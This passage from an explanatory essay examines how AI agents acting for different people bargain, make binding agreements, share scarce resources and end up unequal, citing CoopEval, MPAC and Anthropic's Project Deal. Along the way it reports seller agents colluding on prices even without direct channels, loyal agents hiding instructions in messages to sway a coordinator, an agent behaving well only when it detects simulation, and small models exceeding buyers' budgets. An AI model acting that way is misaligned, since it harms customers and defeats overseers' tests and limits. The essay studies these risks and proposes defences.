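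Ana's agent can't do this for her, even if it knows everything about her. It can report that she would lose $90 worth of working time, and Chloe's agent can report that Chloe is in pain. Both agents may accept both reports and still have no common scale for pain and working time. If each agent sets its own scale, a loyal agent will pick the one that makes its principal's need look largest. Nash bargaining doesn't need a common scale, but it favours whoever can more easily walk away without a deal.

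People do make such comparisons. A nurse in an emergency department makes them all day. But the nurse doesn't work for any one patient, and follows criteria that apply to all of them.

A coordinator can play a similar part. It can consider pain, wages and waiting time together, ask follow-up questions, and notice that Chloe would accept a video call. In experiments, coordinators usually did better than teams of personal agents. But a coordinator has to weigh these things somehow, and if nobody gives it weights, it will use ones it picked up in training, which nobody has had to defend. Loyal agents will then look for wording that sways it, or hide instructions in their messages. One check is to give the coordinator the same facts several times, with the names exchanged and the requests reworded. If this changes which cases get the slots, the coordinator has been counting something besides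 need.

### The six rules compared

| Rule | What it counts | Who gains | How loyal agents exploit it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Speed | People with fast agents | They check constantly and book before their principals need anything | Batches |
| Lottery | Entries | People who care less than the others | They enter under several names, or enter every draw | Identity checks and a limit on entries |
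| Stated need | Reported urgency | The neediest if reports are honest, otherwise people whose agents describe them well | They exaggerate or leave out reassuring facts | Checks with penalties |
| VCG auction | Willingness to pay | People with high stakes and money to spend | They pay rivals to stay out or bid under false names | Identity checks, limits on collusion, and credits instead of money |
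| Voting | Number of supporters | Majorities, and whoever sets the agenda | They submit false rankings | Two options, or the median where wishes are single-peaked |
| Coordinator | Whatever its instructions or training favour | People whose needs match its weights | They tailor their wording or try to manipulate it | Published weights and tests with reworded requests |

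## Making agreements between agents binding

The clinic can impose a rule because it controls the slots. In many dealings nobody has that control, so the agents have to rely on each other's promises.

Suppose Ana and Ben live in different cities and agree to swap board games by post. Each is tired of their own game and values it at only $10, but values the other's at $20. Each person's agent has to decide whether to send the game before it knows what the other agent has done. Ana and Ben don't expect to deal with each other again, and nobody will punish a broken promise.

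| | Ben's agent sends his game | Ben's agent keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent sends her game | Ana $20, Ben $20 | Ana $0, Ben $30 |
| Ana's agent keeps it | Ana $30, Ben $0 | Ana $10, Ben $10 |

Ana is $10 better off if her agent keeps the game, whatever Ben's agent does. The same is true for Ben. So two loyal agents both keep their games, and each principal has $10 when each could have had $20. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The airline queue had the same structure, but there the airline could ignore the extra calls.

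A duty of honesty would help, since it would forbid an agent to promise to send the game when it doesn't intend to. But Ana's agent needs something it can check, because it can't tell an honest agent from one that only sounds honest. Ben's agent might also promise in good faith and then get new instructions from Ben.

### Four ways to make a promise credible

An *enforceable contract* changes the payoffs. Suppose Ana and Ben each agree to pay the other $15 for failing to send the game. If Ben's game arrives, Ana now gets $15 by keeping hers and $20 by sending it. If it doesn't arrive, she gets $10 by keeping hers, because the two penalties cancel out, and $15 by sending it. Sending is better either way. Any penalty above $10 makes sending better if a cheat is certain to have to pay it. If there's only a 50% chance of that, the penalty must be above $20.

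Whoever enforces the contract must be able to verify what each agent did. A courier's receipt proves that Ben's agent sent a parcel, but not that the box contained a game with all its pieces. The enforcer also needs a way to collect any penalty, such as a deposit from each side, because a penalty won't deter someone who can disappear without paying.

If Ana and Ben expect to swap games regularly, the prospect of future swaps can replace the penalty. Suppose each agent sends its game until the other cheats, and never sends one again after that. By cheating, Ana gains $10 now and loses $10 in every later swap. If the chance of another swap after each one is δ, she does at least as well by sending when

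20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 30 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least one-half.

*Reputation* extends the idea to strangers, who can refuse to deal with an agent that has cheated somebody else. They must be able to verify that an agent's record is true and belongs to the agent they are dealing with. If Ana can take a new name for free, she can keep cheating anyone who trusts newcomers. With an 80% chance of another swap, a new identity would have to cost her more than $12.50 to make cheating unprofitable. The record probably also has to follow Ana herself, or she could escape it by switching to another company's agent.

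*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulated attacks by an adversary with many fake identities. When the researchers removed the rules that covered the population of agents as a whole, the adversary captured 66% of a shared resource.

A *mediator* is an outside party that acts for anyone who authorises it, following a plan it publishes in advance. Ana and Ben could use a parcel service whose plan is to deliver both games if it receives both, and to return a game to its owner if it receives only one. If Ben uses the service, Ana gets $20 by using it too and $10 by keeping her game at home. If Ben keeps his game at home, she gets $10 either way. So she never loses by using the service, and neither of them needs to threaten a penalty. But both sides must be able to verify that the service follows its plan and that neither agent can take its game back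 at the last moment.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another solution in 2004, which needs neither an enforcer nor any future dealings. In a *program equilibrium*, each principal submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. Ana's program could consist of one rule:

*If the other program's code is identical to this code, send the game. Otherwise, keep it.*

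If Ben submits the same program, both programs send their games and each person gets $20. If he submits anything else, Ana's program keeps her game and he gets $10 at most. Neither can do better by changing only their own program, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though they play only once.

Requiring identical code is fragile, since one extra space would ruin the deal. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, later described a more robust program. With a small probability, say 5%, it just sends the game. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends because every simulation has a chance of just sending the game. Every program up the chain then copies that choice. A program that always keeps its game gets $11 on average against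 this one, while a program that cooperates gets $20.

Programs can also make unequal deals binding. Ana could submit a program that sends her game 60% of the time if Ben submits a particular program that always sends his, and never sends it otherwise. Ben would get $12 on average and Ana $24. He would still accept if the alternative were $10, so the agents have to bargain over which programs to use.

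For this to work, each side must be able to verify that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that nobody can override it. This is hard with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret well enough to predict what it will do, and its instructions may include secrets such as Ana's lowest price. Simulating the model may not help, because an agent that can recognise a simulation could behave well only when simulated. It would be more realistic for the model to negotiate and then hand the final decision to a short program that both sides can read, on hardware that can prove which program it is running.

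### How well language models use these devices

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these devices using six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which players end up worse off if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the same proportions as Ana's and Ben's. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

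The researchers proved that contracts, mediators, repeated play and a sufficiently detailed reputation system can each support cooperation in equilibrium, although everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too. In practice, their results differed greatly. In the table, 0% means players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually became more common, as they might if users switched to better agents.

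| Device | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any device to encourage cooperation, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time, and competition between models made things slightly worse. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, competition made cooperation nearly universal. This is encouraging for personal agents, since people will presumably choose agents that get them good results.

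Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle a partner's history better, but a marketplace for agents probably shouldn't rely on ratings alone.

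For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design took effect for those who accepted it. One good proposal was often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

A contract can make agents cooperate and still divide the gains unevenly. With contracts available, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, because it also collected payments from other players, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

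The software in the experiment enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan perfectly, at no cost. So the results show that models can use contracts and mediators when they exist. Whether a personal agent could find either outside the laboratory depends on the standards that agents use to deal with each other.

### What the agent protocols provide

*Agent2Agent*, or A2A, is a protocol Google developed for messages between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, describes four core objects. An *Agent Card* lists who an agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A *message* carries text, files or data. A *task* is a piece of work with its own number, status and history, and an *artifact* is whatever the task produces. To arrange the swap, Ana's agent would read the card of Ben's agent, send it a message and follow the task until it received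 an artifact, such as a parcel's tracking number.

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents as "potentially opaque", meaning they can work together without access to each other's internal state. This helps Ana's agent keep her secrets. But program equilibrium requires each agent to know what code the other is running. Ben's agent could send its code in a message, but A2A wouldn't prove that this was the code it ran.

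A2A also leaves others to define what a permission covers. According to the current draft, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the protocol doesn't define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of an authorisation. Ben's agent could therefore accept the swap in a valid message without showing that Ben had agreed to it or that he couldn't later withdraw.

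More than 150 organisations back the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, and some already use it in supply chains and financial services, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) found that only 5 of 22 AI firms were using it.

The main payment standards serve different purposes. *x402*, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, lets an agent pay online without an account, as Aldridge explains.

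1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a file.
2. The website replies with a price and payment terms.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment in a *stablecoin*, a digital token designed to hold a steady value.
4. A third party checks and settles the payment, and the website sends the file.

The buyer pays before the file arrives, so a dishonest seller can take the money and send nothing. x402 can prove that Ana paid, but it can't make the seller deliver. It does have powerful supporters, with American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe among the companies that have joined the foundation behind it, according to *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026).

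The *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) covers payments by agents across different platforms. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) describes it as a possible extension of A2A and of MCP, the protocol agents use to reach tools and data. In the version Google published in 2025, users sign digital mandates that show a seller what their agents are allowed to buy. A mandate is closer to a binding promise than an A2A message is, because the seller can check that Ana approved the purchase.

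Two other standards deal with shopping. The Agentic AI Foundation's *how does agentic commerce work* explains that the Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and Shopify, gives agents a shop's current product information and lets customers keep their loyalty benefits. OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 OpenAI narrowed its use to finding products. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win, because probably none will.

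*ERC-8004* is a draft standard for tracking agents' reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. It has one register for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent checks of their work. The feedback is public and hard to alter, but an agent with a bad record can register again under a new identity.

### A protocol for agents with different principals

None of these standards is designed to record a conflict between two people's agents and how it ended. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a standard that is. The paper argues that A2A assumes a single principal with authority over every agent involved. This is a little too strong, since Google's specification allows for independent agents from different companies. But in an A2A task, one agent asks and another does the work, which doesn't fit two people who both want to decide the same thing.

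MPAC stands for Multi-Principal Agent Coordination. It has 21 types of message, and a dispute goes roughly as follows.

1. The agents join a session and identify themselves.
2. Each agent announces what it plans to do, and which shared things this will affect, before doing it.
3. A central program compares the announcements and issues a conflict report if any of them overlap.
4. Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can give its reasons.
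5. If the agents can't agree, they can escalate the conflict to an arbiter, who may be a human.
6. If nobody settles it in time, the program freezes the disputed part so that no agent can change it.

Qian and colleagues tried this with three Claude agents planning a five-day trip for a father, a mother and a child. The father's agent announced camping as its choice for days 2 and 3. The mother's chose a $220 guesthouse for day 2, so the program reported a conflict. The agents compromised on the guesthouse for day 2 and camping for day 3, then confirmed the whole itinerary in a single step that would take effect either completely or not at all.

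That last step works like the parcel service that delivers both games or neither. But it works only for things the program controls, such as a shared itinerary, so MPAC couldn't make Ben post a board game.

MPAC is still a draft. In its one timed comparison, three agents reviewed some code in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. That was a single run, and the agents without MPAC had to work one after another, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from MPAC itself rather than from working in parallel. Everyone also has to trust the central program, and Qian and colleagues have yet to work out how different organisations would verify each other's signatures.

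| Standard | Identity | Messages | Payment | Conflict records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Agent Cards and login methods | Yes | Only through extensions | No | What a permission covers and how long it lasts |
| x402 | The payer's signature | Only about payment | Yes | No | Whether the seller delivers |
| AP2 | The user's signed approval | Through A2A or MCP | Yes | No, though signed approvals can serve as evidence | Which buyer gets the last item |
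| ERC-8004 | A public register | No | No | Only feedback from clients | Whether feedback is true, and whether a newcomer is a known cheat |
| MPAC | Credentials, except in its most open setting | Yes | No | Yes | Who should win, and who can be trusted to run the session |

### The missing layer

Aldridge lists the questions that agents face when they deal with each other and any standard that answers them. MCP covers whether an agent can reach a resource, x402 whether it can pay, and ERC-8004 whether it is who it claims to be and has behaved well. None of these standards determines who gets a resource when many agents want it, a question Aldridge marks "Not yet answered".

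A shared protocol can let clinics and restaurants set their own rules for allocating appointments and tables, but agents need to know which rule applies. If a clinic has no standard way to tell agents that it will draw names at six o'clock, they may assume that speed matters and send requests all day.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose to fill part of the gap with an extension to A2A that adds bargaining and auction rules. In their auction, each agent submits a bid that only the auctioneer can see, along with a kind of digital fingerprint of the bid. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the amount, but it makes the bid binding because it would no longer match if the agent changed the bid later. It doesn't ensure that the auctioneer is honest or settle whether there should be an auction.

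Groups of agents also lack a standard way to choose such a rule together. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five protocols, including A2A, MCP and ERC-8004. None had a procedure for voting, for recording dissent or for passing a group's decision to a human. A2A's extensions could provide all three, but as of June 2026 nobody had proposed one that did.

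The Scaling Trust programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works on the security side of the problem. Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), an interview with the programme's director, describes the aim as secure coordination between agents that negotiate, share information and deal with physical systems, including when their interests differ. The hardest part, as the word "unbrokered" suggests, is doing this without a company in the middle that everyone has to trust. Each of the four devices needs somebody to vouch for something, whether it's a courier's receipt, a reputation record, a mediator's plan or the program a computer is running. If agents could check these things for themselves, Ana and Ben could make binding deals without depending on a large platform.

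### When the agents are rivals

Devices that help agents keep their promises also help sellers keep prices high, by holding them to an agreed price. Suppose three sellers buy phone cases for $10 each, and 60 customers would pay up to $16 for one. Everyone buys from the cheapest seller. If all three charge $16, they share the customers and each makes a profit of $120. But a seller who cuts the price to $15.90 gets all 60 customers and makes $354. The others then cut their prices too, and the cuts continue until the price is close to $10.

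This is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, and a contract would solve it. If any seller who charges less than $16 has to pay the others $250, cutting the price brings in only $104, so nobody does it.

Anthropic ran a similar market in August 2026 with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

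Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still colluded, using a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because competition also pushes sellers with the same costs towards the same price. A price that stays well above cost is the sign of collusion.

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each can see what the others charge. Suppose three sellers charge $16, and if one cuts its price, the other two drop to $10 permanently. The seller that cut its price makes $354 once and then almost nothing, while staying at $16 would have earned it $360 over three rounds. People who change prices once a week might still take the quick profit, but it lasts only a minute if agents check prices every minute.

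Older and simpler programs have done this too. Aldridge describes experiments from 2020 in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by punishing any rival that cut them, without communicating. In later work on financial markets, trading programs sometimes ended up with the same result because they had all learned in the same flawed way, with no threat of punishment. Language models that share a maker could have such flaws in common. (Batch auctions, which take away the advantage of speed, wouldn't necessarily prevent this.)

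Courts in most countries won't enforce an agreement to fix prices, so members of a cartel can cheat each other, and often do. But a program can enforce the agreement without a court by holding each seller's deposit and automatically paying it out if that seller cheats. Agents that can read each other's code don't need a court either. Progress on binding agreements could therefore remove one of the public's main protections against price fixing.

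### Who bears the cost

Tewolde and colleagues warn that their devices could support collusion, since cooperation between some agents can come at the expense of everyone else. The parties' payoffs alone don't show whether an agreement harms others, because in both the swap and the price agreement, each party gives up a chance to cheat and ends up better off. One also has to look at how the agreement affects people outside it.

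| Agreement | What the parties gain in total | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben swap board games | $20 | Nothing |
| Two agents make one call each to the airline instead of twenty | 20 minutes | Staff handle fewer calls |
| Ana and Ben pay Chloe to stay out of the clinic's auction | $80 | The clinic loses $80 |
| Three sellers charge $16 instead of about $10 | $360 | Customers lose $420 |

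In the last row, 60 customers each pay $6 more. The other 20 no longer buy a case and lose $3 each, a total of $60 that the sellers don't receive.

As with ordinary competition, harm to an outsider isn't enough to condemn an agreement. For example, when 10,000 residents band together against a polluting factory, they mean to cost it money. A better test is whether the parties could fully compensate everyone else and still come out ahead. The phone case sellers couldn't, because they gain $360 and their customers lose $420. The residents could if clean air is worth $50,000 to them and the filters cost the factory $30,000.

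The test has the same weakness as an auction, since it counts a dollar equally whoever loses it. An agreement can also pass without anyone being compensated. Still, the test catches the clearest cases, and a service that enforces contracts between agents could apply it before accepting a contract. For example, the service could refuse any contract between competing sellers that sets what their customers pay, and keep a record of the others for inspectors.

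Refusing contracts and reading messages won't catch agents that match prices through a public board, because those agents have no contract and send each other no messages. The market operator has to monitor the prices directly. It can also simulate the market beforehand, using the same models and known costs, to see how far above cost the prices settle.

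## Correcting for unequal agents

Even in a market where agents keep their promises and sellers don't collude, people with better agents can get better deals. In the earlier example of Ana's desk, she would accept $40 or more and Ben would pay up to $80. Two equally skilled agents might settle on $60, so Ana and Ben would each gain $20. If Ben's agent haggles better and gets the price down to $52, Ben gains $28 and Ana only $12.

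Economists have a version of Nash's product formula that describes what has happened to Ana. It gives her a weight, *w*, and gives Ben the rest:

(Ana's gain)ʷ × (Ben's gain)¹⁻ʷ

The price that maximizes this gives Ana the fraction *w* of the total gain. An even split corresponds to *w* = 0.5, and a price of $52 corresponds to *w* = 0.3. So Ana's weaker agent has the same effect as a rule that gives her a weight of 0.3 and Ben a weight of 0.7. Few people would openly propose that rule, but a market whose rules treat Ana and Ben identically can produce the same result.

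### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, with Claude agents doing all the trading. Anthropic gave each volunteer $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with anybody.

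Four copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned about this only after filling in a survey. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, so nobody lost actual money because of a weaker agent. In that market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

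| What Anthropic measured | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability of a gap this large if the model made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price as seller of the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price as buyer of the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

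A gap of $2.50 is large relative to the median price of $12, and two extra deals is a lot when the average person made about 5.4 in the real market. In the most striking comparison, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

On these estimates, if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. So most of what a better agent gains on price is money the other person loses. An upgrade that nobody else has is worth up to about $2.50 a deal, but if everyone buys it, prices barely change.

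The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to show that people were indifferent, because the same split is consistent with nearly 80% preferring Opus.

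People would understandably miss a gap like this. Someone who would have accepted $30 for the bike will be pleased with $38, and in an ordinary market would never find out about the $65.

Nor could the participants make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. (When Anthropic reran its book swap, the model again mattered more than the instructions.)

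The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small things with colleagues, and both models came from that company. Project Deal can't show how large the gap would be between strangers, or when a business designs its agent to get the most out of customers. Anthropic points out that the price estimates may also be too high, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

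### How far the gap extends

Other companies' models show similar gaps. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over real vehicles, electronic devices and homes. When a weaker model replaced one of two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, it received about 9.5% less as the seller or paid about 2% more as the buyer. On a $10,000 car, the seller would receive about $950 less or the buyer would pay about $200 more.

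The weakest models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a personal device, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was most common when the budget was low, which put the buyers least able to afford it at the greatest risk. These models are now old. A current cheap model would probably do much better against the same opponents, but the opponents it actually faces will have improved too.

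A model's price or reputation is only a rough guide to how well it bargains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models on supply-chain deals and found that they didn't separate neatly into tiers. The flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds to reach a deal and the most basic ones took 2.75, so a quicker agent could beat a cleverer one when delay was costly.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways people's access to agents can differ. *Availability* is whether a person can get and use an agent at all, which depends on language and digital skills as well as money. *Quality* includes intelligence, speed, reliability and access to tools. *Quantity* is how many agents a person can run at once. Ten mediocre agents can sometimes outperform one excellent agent, especially if the ten differ from each other.

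Agents could also reduce inequality. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may get useful help with a tenancy dispute, even if the landlord's agent is better. Sharp and colleagues ask whether societies that already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers should judge agents more strictly, since agents can work at a much larger scale. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. So a remedy should narrow the gap between agents without taking useful agents away from people who had no help before.

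### Better information and better agents

The simplest remedy is to tell people which model represents them, but a model's name means little to most users, and even its tier doesn't reliably predict its results. A more useful label would give test results, such as "sells the same goods for 13% less than our best agent". The 13% is roughly Haiku's $2.68 disadvantage divided by Project Deal's average price of $20. Such a label still wouldn't help people who can't afford a better agent.

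Telling the other side how good an agent is would be riskier, because a strong agent could use the information to decide whom to press hardest. Even the fact that an agent is an AI may count against its principal. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human, partly because other players made them lower first offers. This happened even when the label presented them as delegates for people. The participants were all human, so real agents might fare differently. A sensible rule would be to tell Ana how good her agent is without telling Ben's agent.

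Another remedy is to guarantee everyone an agent good enough to be useful, though some people could still have better ones. Sharp and colleagues discuss this idea as *universal basic agency*, which treats access to an agent as a *primary good*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something people need whatever their aims in life.

Some evidence suggests that inexpensive additions can improve the results of weaker agents. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models extra software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round of a negotiation. In a job negotiation between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the software raised the two sides' combined gain from 75% to 86% of the maximum. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 96% to 97%, while pairs of business students reached 87% without AI. When different models negotiated over several issues, ERNIE-4.5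 rose from twelfth place to seventh with the software, even though its rivals had it too.

A minimum standard would have to rise as other agents improve, because whoever has the better agent gains when agents haggle over a price. Governments would also have to choose between running an agent themselves and subsidising private ones. A single public provider could lock people in and weaken competition, and it would have a conflict of interest whenever a user had a dispute with the government, such as over a tax bill.

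People could pool their money instead. If an excellent negotiating agent costs $200 a month, 100 tenants could hire it for $2 each and deal with the landlord together. But suppose 60 of them want lower rent and 40 want repairs. The agent then has to weigh repairs against rent, and it can't be loyal to each tenant alone. The group needs a rule for this before the bargaining starts, and perhaps a way for a tenant to leave the group.

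*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions a fourth proposal, to certify agents and let them deal only with others of similar ability. This would protect weak agents from strong ones, but Ana couldn't buy anything from people with better agents. It could also leave people with weak agents a smaller total gain to share. The two copies of Gemini were equally matched, yet without the extra software they missed a quarter of the possible gain.

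### Rules that leave less to skill

If every desk of a certain kind costs $60, Ana's agent can't get a bad price for hers. But in the bicycle example, even the best fixed price produced only 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% for the best procedure.

Who chooses the price also matters. In Project Deal, Haiku offered a lab-grown ruby for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus offered the same ruby for $60, and interested buyers bid it up to $65. If each seller's agent posts its own price, a good agent will still get more. To remove that advantage, the price has to come from another source, such as an auction or the market's operator.

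Sealed bids can help if the rule makes honesty the best strategy, because a family doesn't need a clever agent to report its real wishes. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) gives the example of school places in Boston, where some parents got better results by misreporting their preferences and others didn't know to do this. Under the old system, each school first admitted children whose parents had ranked it first. Parents who honestly put a very popular school first could miss out on both that school and their second choice, which had already filled up. The city replaced the system with one in which honest rankings were safe because it wanted the process to be fair.

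People don't always recognise that a rule makes honesty safe, and *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) adds that they may not trust a designer who tells them so. AI agents can make the same mistake, as the older models did when they underbid in sealed auctions. A designer who wants to protect people with weak agents should therefore prefer the format that is easiest to play well, such as an auction in which the price rises step by step.

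Batching addresses differences in speed between agents, but other differences in skill need other remedies. No auction can help Chloe, for example, if her agent has misunderstood how much she wants an evening appointment. Aldridge notes that batching also delays price discovery, so traders wait longer to find out what something is worth.

### Equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority slots. As with the coding agents' credits, users could no longer win auctions by being rich, though some would still have better agents than others.

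The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who published it in 1981. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an island full of useful things that nobody owned. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer sets prices for everything on the island, the survivors say what they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells. Anyone who dislikes the result can ask to run the auction again.

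The result should pass what Dworkin called the *envy test*, meaning nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of goods than their own. Everyone had the same number of clamshells and faced the same prices, so if Ana had preferred Ben's bundle, she could have bought it. People may still end up with very different things. Someone who loves what everyone else wants will get less of it, and Dworkin thought this was fair because the price reflects what others give up.

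The argument depends on each person choosing the best bundle they can afford. If an agent chooses badly, equal budgets can produce unequal results. Suppose Ana and Chloe each have 100 credits to spend on appointments over a year, in auctions where winners pay what they bid. Ana's agent studies past prices and usually wins with a bid of 25, while Chloe's agent bids 50. Ana gets four appointments and Chloe gets two, as if Chloe had started with half as many credits. Charging all winners the same price would remove most of this gap. Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents may bid more effectively and also get more out of whatever they win.

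Equal budgets don't correct for unequal needs either. If Chloe is ill and needs four appointments while Ana needs only one, 100 credits won't go as far for Chloe. Dworkin counted health and talent among a person's resources, and proposed asking what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of bad luck. Suppose one person in 20 has Chloe's illness, and people would have given up 5 of their 100 credits to insure against it before knowing who would get it. Taking 5 credits from everyone would then give each ill person an extra 100, so Chloe would have 195. But someone has to estimate what insurance people would have bought and check who is really ill.

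Wealth can also regain its influence through trade. If Ana can buy Chloe's credits for $20, richer people will end up with more credits. But if the rules forbid such sales, Chloe can't get $20 that she might need more than an appointment. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, get nothing from credits that only agents can spend. Tomašev and colleagues say these people would need some other way to make their preferences count.

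### Finding a gap that nobody notices

To find out whether some users have worse agents, an auditor has to compare each deal with the best one available, which requires knowing what both principals really wanted. Asking users whether they are satisfied probably won't reveal the difference, and neither will reading the agents' conversations. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents reached a deal in 96% of 160 negotiations, and the conversations looked competent. Yet only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-optimal, and on average they lost about a fifth of the possible gain. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, but more than three-quarters of the deals missed it.

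Sales records alone can mislead, because people who pay for better agents may also have better things to sell. Project Deal avoided this problem by assigning models at random and comparing results for the same person and the same item. An auditor could use a similar method.

1. Recruit volunteers, or invent test users, with known wishes and limits.
2. Run several copies of the market with the same users and goods, and randomly change which agent each user has. Include the free agents that most people use.
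3. Compare how much each user gains, both as a buyer and as a seller. Count items that never sold and instructions that agents broke, as well as prices.
4. Find out who uses which agent in real life.

For the last step, Sharp and colleagues propose measuring agent use by income and location, and the performance gap between free and premium agents. Without this information, an auditor could show that one agent is worse than another but not who bears the loss.

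The audit needs many deals. In Project Deal, 44 items sold in both mixed markets, once by Opus and once by the other model, and they fetched $3.64 more on average with Opus. The difference varied widely between items, with a standard deviation of about $9. With the same variation, an auditor would need about 50 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $3.64, and about 650 to detect a gap of $1. Someone who makes five or six deals is unlikely to notice either gap. Yet a person whose agent makes 200 deals a year and loses $2.50 on each would be $500 worse off.

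## Deciding who writes the rules and who hears complaints

An auditor who finds that a popular free agent costs its users $500 a year can publish the figure, but only somebody with more authority can make the provider improve the agent or pay users back. Somebody also has to choose the rules for dealings between agents, which is itself a collective decision.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose the clinic's rule for its two evening slots. The slots are free, so anyone who gets one gains whatever it is worth to them.

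| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value first | $90 | $60 | $0 | $50 |
| First come, first served (Chloe's agent is fastest and Ana's is second) | $90 | $0 | $40 | $43 |
| Longest wait first | $0 | $60 | $40 | $33 |
| Lottery | $60 | $40 | $27 | $42 |

Each of the first three rules beats the lottery by two votes to one, because the two people it guarantees a slot outvote the third. In a vote between any two of those three rules, one person gets a slot either way and the other two disagree. The vote is therefore tied, and whoever breaks the tie decides which of those two goes without a slot.

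### Bargaining over the rules of bargaining

If the three let their agents negotiate over the rule, the agents would need a procedure for negotiating. Ana and Chloe would disagree about that procedure for the same reason they disagree about the rule. The agents would then need another procedure to settle that disagreement, and so on forever.

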